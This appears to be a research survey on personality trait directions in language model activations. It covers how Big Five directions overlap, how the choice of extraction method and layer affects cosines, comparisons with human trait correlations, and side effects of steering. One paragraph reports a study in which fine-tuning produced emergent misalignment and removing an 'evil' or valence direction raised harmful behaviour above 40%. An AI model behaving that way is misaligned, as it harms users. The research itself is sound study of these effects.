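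The choice of tokens also affected steering. In the forced-choice task, directions found by averaging activations over the prompt moved the model steadily from introverted to extraverted choices. Directions from the last token did not fully reverse its preference, and the shares of extraverted and introverted choices levelled off at around 0.6 and 0.4. A study that uses activations only from the last token, as Bhandari and colleagues did, may therefore find different directions from one that averages over many tokens.

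### Single traits and whole persons

The most direct way to avoid correlated scores is to change one trait at a time. If every pair of texts differs only in extraversion, r is 0 and difference of means returns uE, whatever the angle between uE and uO. *Persona Non Grata* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) used 200 pairs of high-trait and low-trait texts for each of the Big Five and still found correlated directions in two models, so correlations between whole characters are not the only source of overlap.

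It is hard to write text that changes only one trait. Zhang and colleagues carefully control the situation and grammar of their sentences, yet the reactions still mix traits. In a traffic jam on the way to a meeting, the person high in neuroticism feels hopeless, while the person low in neuroticism stays positive and looks for practical solutions. Looking for solutions also sounds conscientious. In another pair, the reaction high in openness is to "thrive on brainstorming", which sounds energetic as well as curious. If many pairs mix traits this way, the directions will overlap even though each pair was meant to test one trait.

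Extracting directions from characters brings in the correlations found in fiction, but it also shows how traits combine in a whole person. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026), which studies a different personality framework, computes directions for combinations of functions directly and then measures how much of each combined direction the single-function directions explain. A similar test for the Big Five could show whether the direction for someone both outgoing and careless is the sum of the outgoing and careless directions.

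### High, low and neutral

Subtracting low-trait text from high-trait text assumes that one straight line is enough to describe the trait. A researcher can also compare high-trait text with neutral text. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) defines both:

- bipolar direction = average high − average low
- unipolar direction = average high − average neutral

The terms "unipolar" and "bipolar" are not standard. *Conceptors for Semantic Steering* (2026) calls the high-minus-low direction "unipolar", because steering with it favours one end of the trait. It uses "bipolar" only for the direction found by subtracting neutral text from the average of both ends. This second direction measures whether the text concerns the trait at all.

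The choice of baseline, low-trait or neutral text, can change how much two trait directions overlap. In an invented example with three dimensions, neutral text is at (0, 0, 0). Extraverted text is at (2, 1, 0), introverted text at (−2, 1, 0), conscientious text at (0, 1, 2) and careless text at (0, 1, −2). The second number could represent having a strong personality of any kind. High minus low gives (4, 0, 0) for extraversion and (0, 0, 4) for conscientiousness, with a cosine of 0. High minus neutral gives (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), with a cosine of 0.2. Vectors for single poles, such as those in *PERSONA*, may contain a similar shared component, which high minus low would cancel.

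In *Stable and Explainable Personality Trait Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Ma, Zhang and Weng (2026) use a neutral prompt to estimate a model's default personality. They draw a line from the average low-trait activation to the average high-trait activation and find the point on it closest to the neutral prompt's activation. If that point is a quarter of the way along, and a judge scores the low-trait answers at 10 and the high-trait answers at 90, the model's default score is 10 + 0.25 × 80 = 30.

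The calculation ignores how far the neutral activation is from the line. For example, if the low end is at (0, 0) and the high end is at (4, 0), neutral activations at (1, 0) and (1, 3) both get 0.25. Ma and colleagues also set values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so a neutral activation beyond one end gets the same result as one at that end. Their theoretical argument assumes that trait scores change almost linearly for small movements around an activation, so it isn't independent evidence that high, neutral and low text lie on one line.

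*PersonaManifold* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that each trait has a single direction. In three models, the activations of different personas formed a curved surface with an estimated 15 to 23 dimensions. The number of dimensions alone doesn't contradict the Big Five, because personas also differ in profession, knowledge and style. But if the surface is curved along a trait, the direction from low to neutral will differ from the direction from neutral to high, and a single cosine between two traits will average over these differences.

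### The active persona

A trait's direction can also depend on the role the model is playing. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (ICML 2026) compares trait vectors extracted from a model in its usual assistant role with vectors for the same traits extracted under other personas. The representation of a trait, such as assertiveness, varied with the persona. These differences were consistent across traits and personas, and corresponded to differences in how well the vectors worked for steering and monitoring.

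A cosine matrix computed from the default assistant may not hold when the model plays a villain or a doctor. Persona vectors usually come from the assistant following an instruction, while Frising and Balcells combined hundreds of characters. If each character has a slightly different extraversion direction, the regression fits one direction to all of them, which may not match any single character well. This could lower or raise the cosines between traits, depending on whether the traits' directions shift in the same way across characters.

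### A comparison on the same data

To measure how much of the disagreement comes from the method, a researcher would need to apply every method to the same model, layer and texts. *SwordBench* does something close to this for image models, comparing support vector machines, logistic regression, sparse autoencoders and several others. No published study appears to have done it for the Big Five in a language model. Frising and Balcells compared regression with SVD. Zhang and colleagues compared sparse-autoencoder features with difference of means, but only for steering, not for overlap.

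Such a study would score every text on all five traits, and then select one set of texts in which the scores are uncorrelated and another in which they correlate. For two traits and little noise, the expected cosines are:

| Cosine between the model's own axes | Score correlation | Difference of means | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | −0.40 |
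| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.85 | −0.40 |

If the overlap from difference of means disappeared in texts where the traits are uncorrelated, it would have come from the data. If it remained and regression gave a negative cosine, the model's own axes would probably overlap. The study would also need a split-half check to rule out noise as the cause of any low cosines.

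## Does the answer change from layer to layer?

Researchers who report one cosine between two traits have either picked a layer or combined several. The cosine could differ between layers even with the same texts and extraction method.

As a rough guide, early layers mostly reflect the wording of a text, middle layers its meaning, and late layers the word the model is about to produce. Suppose the high-trait sentence is "I love meeting new people" for extraversion and "I love trying new ideas" for openness. If the low-trait sentences lack "love" and "new", both directions could point partly towards those words in an early layer. The directions could separate in a middle layer, because one sentence is about company and the other about ideas, then overlap again near the output if both traits make an exclamation mark more likely.

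Experiments on personality loosely match this pattern. In *Psychological Concept Neurons*, classifiers could identify which Big Five trait a questionnaire item concerns with high accuracy from about a fifth of the way through the model onward. *Probing then Editing Response Personality of Large Language Models* measured how much information each layer held about the personality a prompt had assigned to the model. This information rose rapidly between about layers 5 and 12, and the personalities were almost perfectly separable in the upper layers. An extraversion direction from an early layer may therefore represent sociability as a topic, while one from a later layer may represent a sociable speaker.

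### Published evidence on overlap by layer

Frising and Balcells show low inner products at layer 18 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80 layers, well before the middle to late layers where their directions best separated personality adjectives. They remark that other layers behave in the same way, which is reassuring but doesn't rule out the inner products drifting from, say, 0.1 to 0.3 across layers.

No one appears to have published the cosines between the Big Five directions layer by layer. Frising and Balcells have released their code and data, and their method already produces five directions at every layer, so computing the cosines would take little extra work.

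Some layer-by-layer cosine curves in personality research don't measure how two traits relate to each other. *Personality Vector* (2025), for example, compares a model's activations with those of a copy trained further to express a trait. The cosine shows how far the training moved the activations, and it falls steadily with depth.

The closest evidence comes from *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, although it covers 385 pairs of opposite traits instead of the Big Five. The paper compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with human ratings at various layers of the model, which has 28. The correlation across all pairs of traits peaked at 0.765 at layer 20, and two other ways of prompting the model also produced a peak there. Because the match with human ratings varies by layer, the measured relations between traits must vary too. Some of this variation could be noise, because directions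 may be less reliable at some layers than at others. The peak also doesn't show whether overlaps between directions grow or shrink with depth.

### Three different choices of layer

Researchers looking for the "best layer" for a trait make up to three separate choices: where to compute the direction, where to add it when steering, and where to look for the clearest difference between high-trait and low-trait text. Only the first choice affects the cosine between trait directions.

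| Study | Where they computed the direction | Where they added it | Where it best separated the traits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frising and Balcells | Every layer; overlaps shown for layer 18 | All layers at once | Middle to late layers |
| Bhandari and colleagues | Weighted average of layers | One fixed layer per trait, plus one chosen for each prompt | Used to set the weights |
| *PERSONA* | Layer 20 | Layer 20 | Not the basis for the choice |

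The layer that best separates high from low levels of a trait may not be the best layer for steering. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026) had 14 models answer "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described them. Classifiers trained on the activations for these answers separated high from low traits perfectly at every layer of every model, so separation gave no reason to prefer one layer over another. Directions from these classifiers rarely produced the strongest steering in open-ended answers, probably in part because the classifiers had learned to distinguish "Yes" from "No".

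### Where steering works best

Feng and colleagues chose layer 20 in *PERSONA* by testing five layers. At each layer, they added the ten vectors one at a time with a strength of 1. Another model scored how strongly the answers showed the intended trait, from 0 to 100. The table gives the average over all ten vectors and the scores for four of them. The first row comes from a separate test without steering.

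| Layer | Average | Careless | Outgoing | Nervous | Dependable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 49.4 | 2.8 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 93.5 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 48.3 | 14.1 | 93.9 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 56.5 | 17.2 | 94.1 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 65.6 | 19.5 | 93.8 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 93.7 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 63.9 | 21.2 | 94.0 |

Layer 20 was best for eight of the ten vectors. The exceptions were dependable and calm, traits the model already expressed so strongly that steering could barely raise them. The careless vector alone accounts for nearly half of the rise in the average between layers 15 and 20. The peak is also less sharp than the table suggests, because in a second experiment the outgoing vector scored between 80 and 85 at every layer from 18 to 22.

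Feng and colleagues used the same strength at every layer, so a layer where steering seemed weaker might have worked as well with a larger multiple. Blas and colleagues instead increased the strength at each layer until the writing became less fluent. They measured strength in units of half the distance between the average high-trait and low-trait activations at that layer, because the same multiple of a length-1 direction can be a large push at one layer and a tiny one at another. Steering open-ended answers generally worked best near the middle of the model, but the exact layer depended on the trait and on whether they were raising or lowering it. The best layer for raising openness in Gemma 3 12B, for example, was layer 26 of 48. Scores on a multiple-choice questionnaire showed no such pattern, so the best layer also depends on the test.

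For each trait, Bhandari and colleagues chose the layer where the model's output was most sensitive to adding the trait's direction. They gave the model neutral prompts, added a very small multiple of the direction at one layer at a time, and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. This method doesn't score the trait itself, and the change could be towards something unrelated, so they needed separate tests to show that steering had the intended effect. Frising and Balcells, by contrast, saw no systematic difference when they added their directions at different layers.

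Sheta's *Not Neurotic Enough!* (2026) compared three ways of steering small Llama models: adding a trait direction, steering with a probe, and removing the part of the activation that lies along the direction. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer either up or down. *The Steerable Self*, which appears to describe the same experiments, reports that adding the direction raised the average trait score by about 25% at the best layer. The other two methods had no reliable effect on behaviour, although they had the same peak layers. The paper describes the traits as linearly organised in early to middle layers, earlier than the layer that worked best in *PERSONA*.

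All these results are about how strongly the directions steer the model. Two directions can both steer strongly at a layer whether their cosine is 0.7 or 0. But if a researcher picks the best layer for each trait separately, the five directions may come from different layers, which makes the cosines between them harder to interpret.

### Directions from different layers

Directions from different layers have the same number of coordinates, so a cosine between them is easy to compute. The difficulty is that a trait's own direction can change with depth. In this invented case, extraversion and openness are perpendicular at both layers:

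| Layer | Extraversion | Openness |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 20 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

The cosine between extraversion at layer 20 and openness at layer 10 is 1, but swapping the layers changes it to −1. Neither value measures how the two traits relate within any single layer.

In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) computed directions for six personas, including "evil" and "humorous", and compared each direction with itself across layers. The directions changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after one attention block (at layer 20 in Qwen2.5-7B and layer 14 in Llama-3.1-8B), and then stayed stable until the last layer. If Big Five directions behave the same way, comparing one trait's direction at layer 22 with another's at layer 26 in Qwen2.5-7B is fairly safe, but a comparison between layers 10 and 22 would reflect both the difference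 between the traits and the turn at layer 20.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compared vectors from different layers, though these were meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful, not to represent personality. In Gemma 3 12B, three vectors from layers between 12 and 41 had cosines of 0.49 to 0.82 with one another. In another comparison, a vector from layer 3 aligned with none of the others. The cause could be its dataset, or only that layer 3 is very early. To remove the difference in layer, the researchers also computed a set of vectors at one common layer in the middle of the model.

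If recomputing isn't possible, the cosine between each trait's own directions at the same two layers gives a baseline. Suppose the extraversion directions at layers 10 and 20 have a cosine of 0.4, and so do the openness directions. A cosine of 0.3 between extraversion at layer 10 and openness at layer 20 would then be high, because even directions for the same trait have a cosine of only 0.4 across these layers.

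### What averaging over layers does

Combining layers, as Bhandari and colleagues did before computing their cosines, can raise the overlap above its value at any single layer. Suppose that each trait's direction at each layer is the sum of two perpendicular parts. One part is the same for both traits and all layers, such as a general enthusiasm. The other is specific to the trait and points somewhere new at every layer. Let the shared part have a squared length of 0.25 and the specific part a squared length of 1. At a single layer, the cosine between the traits is

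0.25 / (0.25 + 1) = 0.20

Averaging ten layers leaves the shared part unchanged. The ten specific parts are perpendicular to one another, so their average has a squared length of only 1/10. The cosine becomes

0.25 / (0.25 + 0.1) = 0.71

If the cosine at one layer is k, averaging n layers gives a cosine of nk / (1 + (n − 1)k). This is the Spearman–Brown formula extended from two halves to n parts. Averaging layers makes the shared part stand out, just as adding data makes a signal stand out from noise.

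In this extreme example, extraversion at one layer is no closer to extraversion at the next layer than to openness. Real directions probably change less between layers, as did the ones Izawa and colleagues tracked. The next table shows the effect of averaging ten layers when a trait's specific parts are similar across layers.

| Average cosine between a trait's specific parts at different layers | Cosine between the two traits after averaging |
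|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.9 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.20 |

Unequal weights also reduce the effect. If one layer has half the weight and ten others share the rest equally, the 0.71 falls to 0.48.

Averaging can also lower the overlap if the part specific to each trait is stable and the shared part changes from layer to layer. In that case, averaging over the same ten layers reduces a cosine of 0.20 to 0.02. The shared part could change this way if two traits share vocabulary in the early layers and tone in the late ones. Averaging keeps whatever is stable across layers, and nobody has shown whether that is what the Big Five have in common or what distinguishes them.

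Averaging may therefore have caused the high cosines that Bhandari and colleagues found, but this isn't established. Under the extreme assumption, with ten equally weighted layers, cosines of only 0.06 at each layer could produce their average absolute cosine of 0.39. But *PERSONA* used a single layer and still found cosines of up to 0.75, so large overlaps can occur without averaging.

Bhandari and colleagues could test whether averaging caused the overlap by computing the ten cosines at each layer and comparing them with the cosines of the combined directions. If it did, the single-layer cosines would be clearly lower at most layers, and the directions for the same trait at distant layers would have low cosines with each other. If the single-layer cosines were already around 0.39, the overlap would have to come from the model or the texts.

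## Do the overlaps match the human pattern?

The overlaps match the human pattern in sign but not in size. In the cosine matrix from Bhandari and colleagues, neuroticism points away from the other four traits, and those four point partly the same way, as people's scores would suggest. But the pairs of traits that overlap most in the model are mostly not the pairs that correlate most in people.

### The ten pairs side by side

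The table uses samples of people from China (*Psychometric Evaluation of Chinese-Language 44-Item and 10-Item Big Five Personality Inventories*), Greece (*Standardization of the NEO-PI-3 in the Greek general population*), Japan (*Who excels in online learning in Japan?*) and the Netherlands (*The Amsterdam Open MRI Collection*, 927 people). Each study published all ten correlations between the Big Five traits, and each used a different questionnaire. Emotional stability replaces neuroticism throughout. The model column contains cosines instead of correlations.

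| Pair | Model | China | Greece | Japan | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness, extraversion | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Agreeableness, emotional stability | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| Openness, emotional stability | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.00 | −0.15 |
| Extraversion, emotional stability | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Conscientiousness, emotional stability | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
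| Openness, agreeableness | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.17 | −0.06 |
| Openness, conscientiousness | 0.33 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 | −0.19 |
| Conscientiousness, agreeableness | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Extraversion, agreeableness | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.13 | −0.13 |
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.04 | 0.27 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| **Average** | **0.39** | **0.33** | **0.38** | **0.17** | **0.08** |

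Two pairs differ noticeably from the human pattern. Openness and emotional stability overlap at 0.48 in the model, but their correlation in people is never above 0.13. Conscientiousness and extraversion are almost perpendicular in the model, although they correlate positively in all four human samples.

Openness has the lowest average correlation with the other traits in every human sample. In the model, its average cosine with the others is 0.47, almost the highest of the five.

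Average correlations depend heavily on the questionnaire, so they are a poor basis for comparison. In the Chinese sample, the average falls from 0.33 to 0.18 when the same people are scored on only ten of the 44 items. The order of the ten trait pairs, from most to least correlated, is more informative.

### How neuroticism inflates the match

We can compare the patterns by correlating the ten cosines with the ten human correlations. The result depends heavily on whether the fifth trait is treated as emotional stability or neuroticism.

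| Human sample | Using emotional stability | Using neuroticism |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.36 | 0.92 |
| Greece | −0.16 | 0.80 |
| Japan | −0.13 | 0.85 |
| Netherlands | 0.20 | 0.43 |

When neuroticism is included, the model's cosines form two clusters. The six trait pairs without neuroticism average 0.33, and the four pairs with it average −0.48. Most human samples have the same two clusters, and the correlation between the model's cosines and the human correlations mainly measures the gap between them. A made-up human matrix with correlations all of the same size, negative only for the four neuroticism pairs, would correlate at 0.93 with the model's cosines, which is higher than for any real sample.

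The agreement in sign is still evidence, but it counts as one piece of evidence, not ten. Suppose the five directions share a single axis and each can point either way along it. The ten signs can then form only 16 patterns, one of which has neuroticism opposed to the other four traits. All ten signs would therefore have a 1 in 16 chance of matching by accident.

The human samples resemble one another much more than the model resembles any of them. They share a pattern beyond the signs, and the model's cosines show little of it. With emotional stability in place of neuroticism, the six correlations between pairs of human samples range from 0.52 to 0.81. *The Amsterdam Open MRI Collection* uses neuroticism and reports an average correlation of 0.74 between its largest sample and two smaller ones. Switching to emotional stability lowers one of those correlations only from 0.73 to 0.65.

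### Shuffling the traits

A permutation test shows how often a match this good would occur if the trait names didn't matter. There are 120 ways to assign the five names to the model's five directions. One, for example, swaps the names "extraversion" and "conscientiousness" and leaves the other three in place. For each assignment, we can recompute the correlation with the human matrix.

The Chinese sample gives the best match, 0.36 with emotional stability. Of the 120 labellings, 21 match at least this well, including the correct one, so a match this good could easily arise by chance (probability 21/120 = 0.18).

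When neuroticism is included, the apparently significant match with the Chinese sample again comes from the signs. Only 5 of the 120 labellings match the sample at least as well as the correct one, a probability of 0.04, which many researchers would call significant. But 96 of the labellings attach the name "neuroticism" to another direction, which puts the negative signs in the wrong places. Among the 24 that leave neuroticism in place, the same 5 do at least as well, or about one in five.

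The test can detect a good match even with only five traits. A labelling needs a correlation of about 0.57 with the Chinese sample to be among the best six of the 120, and most of the correlations between human samples are at least that high. But leaving out a single pair of traits can change the result considerably. Without the pair of openness and emotional stability, the model's correlation with the Chinese sample rises from 0.36 to 0.58. Without the pair of openness and extraversion, it falls to 0.26.

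Ten cosines from one study can show that this set of directions doesn't closely follow the human pattern, but not that the same is true of language models in general. The cosines all come from the same five directions, so an error in one direction affects four of them, and Bhandari and colleagues give no margins of error. A second matrix of cosines from another dataset would add more than any further analysis of the first.

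### Stability, plasticity and the general factor

If the directions followed the higher-order factors, they should overlap most within two groups of traits: stability (agreeableness, conscientiousness and emotional stability) and plasticity (extraversion and openness). The four cosines within these groups average 0.50, and the six between them average 0.32. In the Chinese sample, the corresponding averages are 0.40 and 0.27.

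Five traits can be divided into a pair and a group of three in ten ways. The division into stability and plasticity gives the largest gap in the model's matrix, but only barely. The next largest comes from grouping agreeableness with conscientiousness, and emotional stability with extraversion and openness, which gives averages of 0.49 and 0.33. Psychologists have not proposed that grouping, so the support for stability and plasticity is weak. Even a clear lead would have had a 1 in 10 chance of arising by accident.

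The eigenvectors of the cosine matrix show what its main axes consist of. Each eigenvector gives a weight to every trait:

| Trait | First eigenvector | Second eigenvector |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.51 | −0.31 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| Extraversion | 0.43 | −0.62 |
| Agreeableness | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| Emotional stability | 0.51 | 0.14 |

All five traits have positive weights on the first eigenvector, so it runs from the undesirable to the desirable end of every trait, as a general factor would. This adds nothing to what the cosines already show, because whenever all the entries in a cosine matrix are positive, the first eigenvector's weights all have the same sign, whatever the cause.

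The model's weights on the first eigenvector differ from the human ones. Openness has the smallest weight in the Chinese sample (0.35) but one of the largest in the model, where conscientiousness has the smallest.

The second eigenvector separates agreeableness and conscientiousness from extraversion and openness. Emotional stability is on the same side as agreeableness and conscientiousness, as the stability factor predicts, but its weight is small. The axis mostly contrasts conscientiousness with extraversion, the pair whose cosine is unusually low.

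Another measure does agree with the human data. In *The Overall Strength of the GFP*, Musek divides the variance explained by the first component by the variance explained by the first two together. The ratio is 0.69 for the meta-analysis by van der Linden and colleagues and between 0.61 and 0.82 across all 21 datasets. It is 0.71 for the model's matrix. The first component is about as dominant in the model's directions as in people's scores, but the ratio doesn't depend on which traits contribute to that component.

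### A test that compares like with like

All these comparisons are between cosines and score correlations, which are different quantities. Even a perfect model of human personality could have cosines that differ from human correlations.

For a fair test, a researcher would compute the five directions from one set of texts, then project passages from several hundred other personas onto them to give each persona five scores. The researcher would then compare the ten correlations between these scores with those from people's ratings of the same personas. Using the same personas matters because fiction may combine traits differently from life. For example, kind heroes are often brave and calm too.

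No one appears to have published this test for the Big Five. Frising and Balcells have the activations and questionnaire scores of 406 characters, but they used those scores to fit their directions. Projecting the same characters onto those directions would partly reproduce the scores' correlations, so the test needs new characters. Ma and colleagues score a model on all five traits by projecting its activations, and their method could also be applied to personas.

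The closest published work is *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, which uses 385 pairs of opposite traits. The human data come from volunteers who rated 2,000 fictional characters on scales such as joyful–miserable. Model and human relations between traits had an overall correlation of 0.77, which fell only to 0.71 when the researchers removed comparisons between near-synonyms. None of 10,000 random relabellings produced a match nearly as close.

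This is much stronger evidence of a human pattern than the ten cosines for the Big Five. But it also compares relations between directions with correlations between scores, and signs may again account for part of the match. The order of each scale's ends is arbitrary, so "joyful–miserable" and "cruel–kind" are negatively related in both people and the model because one starts with its good end and the other with its bad end. Scoring every scale towards its desirable end and repeating the comparison would show how much of the match remains.

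The researchers also projected dialogue from 256 characters they had not used to make the directions. For each character, they correlated the 385 projected scores with people's ratings. The median correlation was 0.33, and 95% of the correlations were positive. This shows that the directions carry over to new text, but each correlation was calculated within a single character. A direct comparison with the human pattern would correlate pairs of traits across characters.

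The dialogue experiment also shows a risk with that test. Aladdin's clever talk made him score as studious and disciplined, whereas people rated him as a spontaneous goof-off. Projected scores may reflect how a character speaks, so their correlations could differ from those in human ratings even if the directions are good.

### Trait correlations in models' answers

Other researchers have compared how trait scores correlate in models' test answers and in people's. These comparisons don't involve directions inside the model.

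*BIG5-CHAT* (2024), the source of Bhandari and colleagues' dataset, compares the correlations between traits in models with those in 619,000 people who answered a Big Five questionnaire. The researchers gave models high or low levels of each trait through prompts or further training. They measured the distance between the model and human correlation matrices by squaring the differences between matching entries, adding them up and taking the square root.

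| Method | Distance from the human matrix | Typical difference per pair |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 2.10 | 0.47 |
| Supervised fine-tuning (training on example texts) | 1.55 | 0.35 |
| Preference training (training on preferred and rejected texts) | 2.06 | 0.46 |

The paper concludes that the trained models, particularly those trained on example texts, capture human correlations better than prompted ones. But a typical difference of 0.35 is as large as many human correlations. A model whose five traits didn't correlate at all would be at a distance of 1.53 from the Chinese sample. Unless the 619,000 people had stronger correlations than the Chinese sample, even the best method did no better than assuming the traits are independent.

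The correlations between traits may be stronger in models than in humans. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), models with assigned personalities took a test that also covered the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). The correlations followed the human trend but were stronger. For example, agreeableness had a strong negative correlation with the Dark Triad traits. The researchers suspect that explicit instructions to show a trait made the models exaggerate it.

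*Limited Ability of LLMs to Simulate Human Psychological Behaviours* (2024) similarly found that factor analysis of the models' questionnaire answers did not recover the Big Five, most likely because the traits varied together too closely. When GPT-4 answered as generic personas, its answers also fitted the five-factor structure less well than human answers did, mainly because of neuroticism.

Strong correlations between a model's answers about different traits don't prove that its trait directions overlap. If an instruction to be kind also makes the model act calm and organised, it moves the activations along three directions at once, so the answers can correlate even if the directions are perpendicular.

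### Traits that occur together in text

Feng and colleagues propose in *PERSONA* that models learn the overlaps from descriptions of people. Models do learn how people group personality words. *Rediscovering the Latent Dimensions of Personality with Large Language Models* (2024) analyses the probabilities that models give to trait adjectives and finds that five factors resembling the Big Five explain 74.3% of the variance. But singular-value decomposition, the method used, always gives perpendicular factors, so the result can't show whether the traits overlap.

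The co-occurrence explanation predicts that traits overlap more when writers more often attribute them to the same person. The cosine of 0.48 between openness and emotional stability is a useful test because people's questionnaire scores give little reason to expect it. A researcher could count how often novels, biographies and forum posts describe open people as calm. If these texts pair the two traits no more often than they pair traits with lower cosines, co-occurrence can't explain this overlap. Finding the same cosines in models trained on texts with clearly different combinations of traits would also count against the explanation.

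### A good-versus-bad dimension

The directions could also overlap because each contains some general approval or disapproval. Text high in openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness or emotional stability usually describes a more likeable person than text low in these traits. A shared good-versus-bad component would make all ten cosines positive.

On its own, this component doesn't fit the cosine matrix. If the directions shared nothing else, each cosine would be the product of two loadings, as with a single factor in people. Estimating the five loadings from eight of the cosines gives these predictions for the other two:

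| Pair | Predicted cosine | Measured cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness, extraversion | 0.23 | 0.04 |
| Openness, extraversion | 0.28 | 0.68 |

At least one further component must be involved. Enthusiasm, which may link extraversion with openness, could also set extraversion apart from sober, careful conscientiousness.

*Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs* also found more than one main dimension. The first component of its 385 directions explained 37% of the variance and ran from knowledgeable and precise to ignorant and vague. The second explained 22% and ran from warm and cheerful to cold and hostile. Psychologists found similar intellectual and social dimensions in human judgements in the 1960s. Each dimension has a good end and a bad end, so someone can be good on one and bad on the other, like a brilliant but cruel scientist.

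Separate evidence suggests that models have a good-versus-bad direction that affects behaviour. In *Intrinsic Guardrails*, Aneja, Mittal and colleagues (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow and apparently harmless task makes a model behave harmfully in many other situations. They mapped directions for the Big Five, the Dark Triad and behaviours such as flattery, and introduced a "Semantic Valence Vector" meant to isolate social good and bad. Removing this vector or a similar one for "evil" raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above 40%, while strengthening them reduced it to less than 3%.

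These experiments show that social valence matters for harmful behaviour, but they don't establish that it explains the overlap between the Big Five directions. To test that, a researcher could compute a good-versus-bad direction from texts that don't describe personality, such as praise and criticism of restaurants, and subtract it from all five trait directions. If the cosines between the trait directions barely changed, general approval would not be the cause of the overlap.

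Another test would separate a trait from its desirability by using opposites that are both compliments, such as "cautious" and "bold", or both criticisms, such as "timid" and "reckless". A direction computed from these pairs should contain little information about desirability. If such directions still overlapped as much as before, desirability would not explain the overlap.

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) looked for five independent directions for how an AI agent behaves, but found one dominant axis, which governed whether the model asked the user or acted by itself. The paper compares this axis to the general factor of personality. But neither asking nor acting is better in every situation, so the main axis of a set of traits doesn't have to run from good to bad.

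### Assistant training

Developers train chatbots to be helpful, polite and calm, which could change how the models represent personality. Salecha and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire and found that the models skewed their answers towards socially desirable ones. The bias changed GPT-4's answers by 1.20 human standard deviations and Llama 3's by 0.98. Newer models appeared more biased.

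Later experiments with open-ended answers gave similar results. When Zeng and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B, the score for impoliteness rose by 41 points on average, but the scores for respectfulness and dependability, which the model already expressed by default, did not rise. In questionnaire tests by Bhandari and colleagues, five models without steering averaged 3.8 out of 5 for agreeableness and 1.6 for neuroticism. But they averaged only 2.9 for conscientiousness and 2.7 for extraversion, so their default personality was less desirable on those two traits.

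Training a model to show desirable traits by default would not by itself make those traits correlate. If training raised every persona's agreeableness and emotional stability by the same amount, the correlation between the two would stay the same. To change the correlation, training would have to affect some personas or answers more than others. Training could also make the trait directions overlap if the model represented all undesirable behaviour as a departure from its role as an assistant. The low ends of conscientiousness, agreeableness and emotional stability would then share a component, and subtracting the low end of each trait from its high end would put that component into all three directions.

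Computing the directions from the same texts in a chatbot and in its base model, the version from before assistant training, would test whether that training caused the overlaps. If the base model had the same cosines, assistant training could not have caused them. Aneja and colleagues found that the geometry of personality stayed highly stable when further training made aligned models misaligned, which suggests that some kinds of training change behaviour without rearranging the trait directions. But their models were already aligned at the start, so the geometry could have formed earlier, during assistant training.

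### Artefacts of extraction

The overlap may also come from correlated traits in the example texts or from averaging over layers. Neither effect has to follow the human pattern, so the extraction method is a good candidate explanation for the unusual cosine between openness and emotional stability.

Bhandari and colleagues give sample answers that suggest how this could happen. When they steered a model towards low openness, it wrote, "I'm not very good at trying new things," and then expressed a preference for the familiar. This sounds insecure as well as conventional. When steered towards low conscientiousness, the model wrote about wanting to play video games instead of writing an essay, but also about worrying that it would fail. If the texts used to compute the directions mix traits in the same way, low openness and low conscientiousness would both overlap with neuroticism. A careless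 but lively tone in those texts could also reduce the overlap between conscientiousness and extraversion.

Two sample answers are weak evidence, and they came from the steered model, not the original texts. Extraction would be an unlikely cause of the overlap if judges rated the original texts and found openness and emotional stability uncorrelated, or if directions from a balanced set of texts at a single layer still had a cosine near 0.48.

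## Does steering one trait change the others, and does orthogonalisation prevent it?

Steering one Big Five trait usually changes others too. In the most complete published test, on two models with 8 billion parameters, the side effects were often as large as the intended change. Orthogonalising the directions (making them perpendicular to one another) removed only a few of these side effects. Another group measured much smaller side effects, probably in part because it scored the text differently.

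### What the cosines predict

As in the toy model, where all directions have length 1, adding a·dᵢ to an activation changes its reading on another direction dⱼ by

change in reading on j = a × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)

In the matrix from Bhandari and colleagues, the extraversion and openness directions have a cosine of 0.682, so steering extraversion with strength 1 raises the openness reading by 0.68. It also raises the agreeableness reading by 0.25, lowers the neuroticism reading by 0.46 and barely changes the conscientiousness reading.

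This calculation is exact only for readings at the layer where the researcher adds the vector. Applying it to the model's text assumes that trait scores rise and fall with the readings. If they do, and all five traits respond on the same scale, spillover should be symmetric, because cosines are, and should never exceed the intended change, because no cosine is larger than 1.

### Ways to remove the overlap

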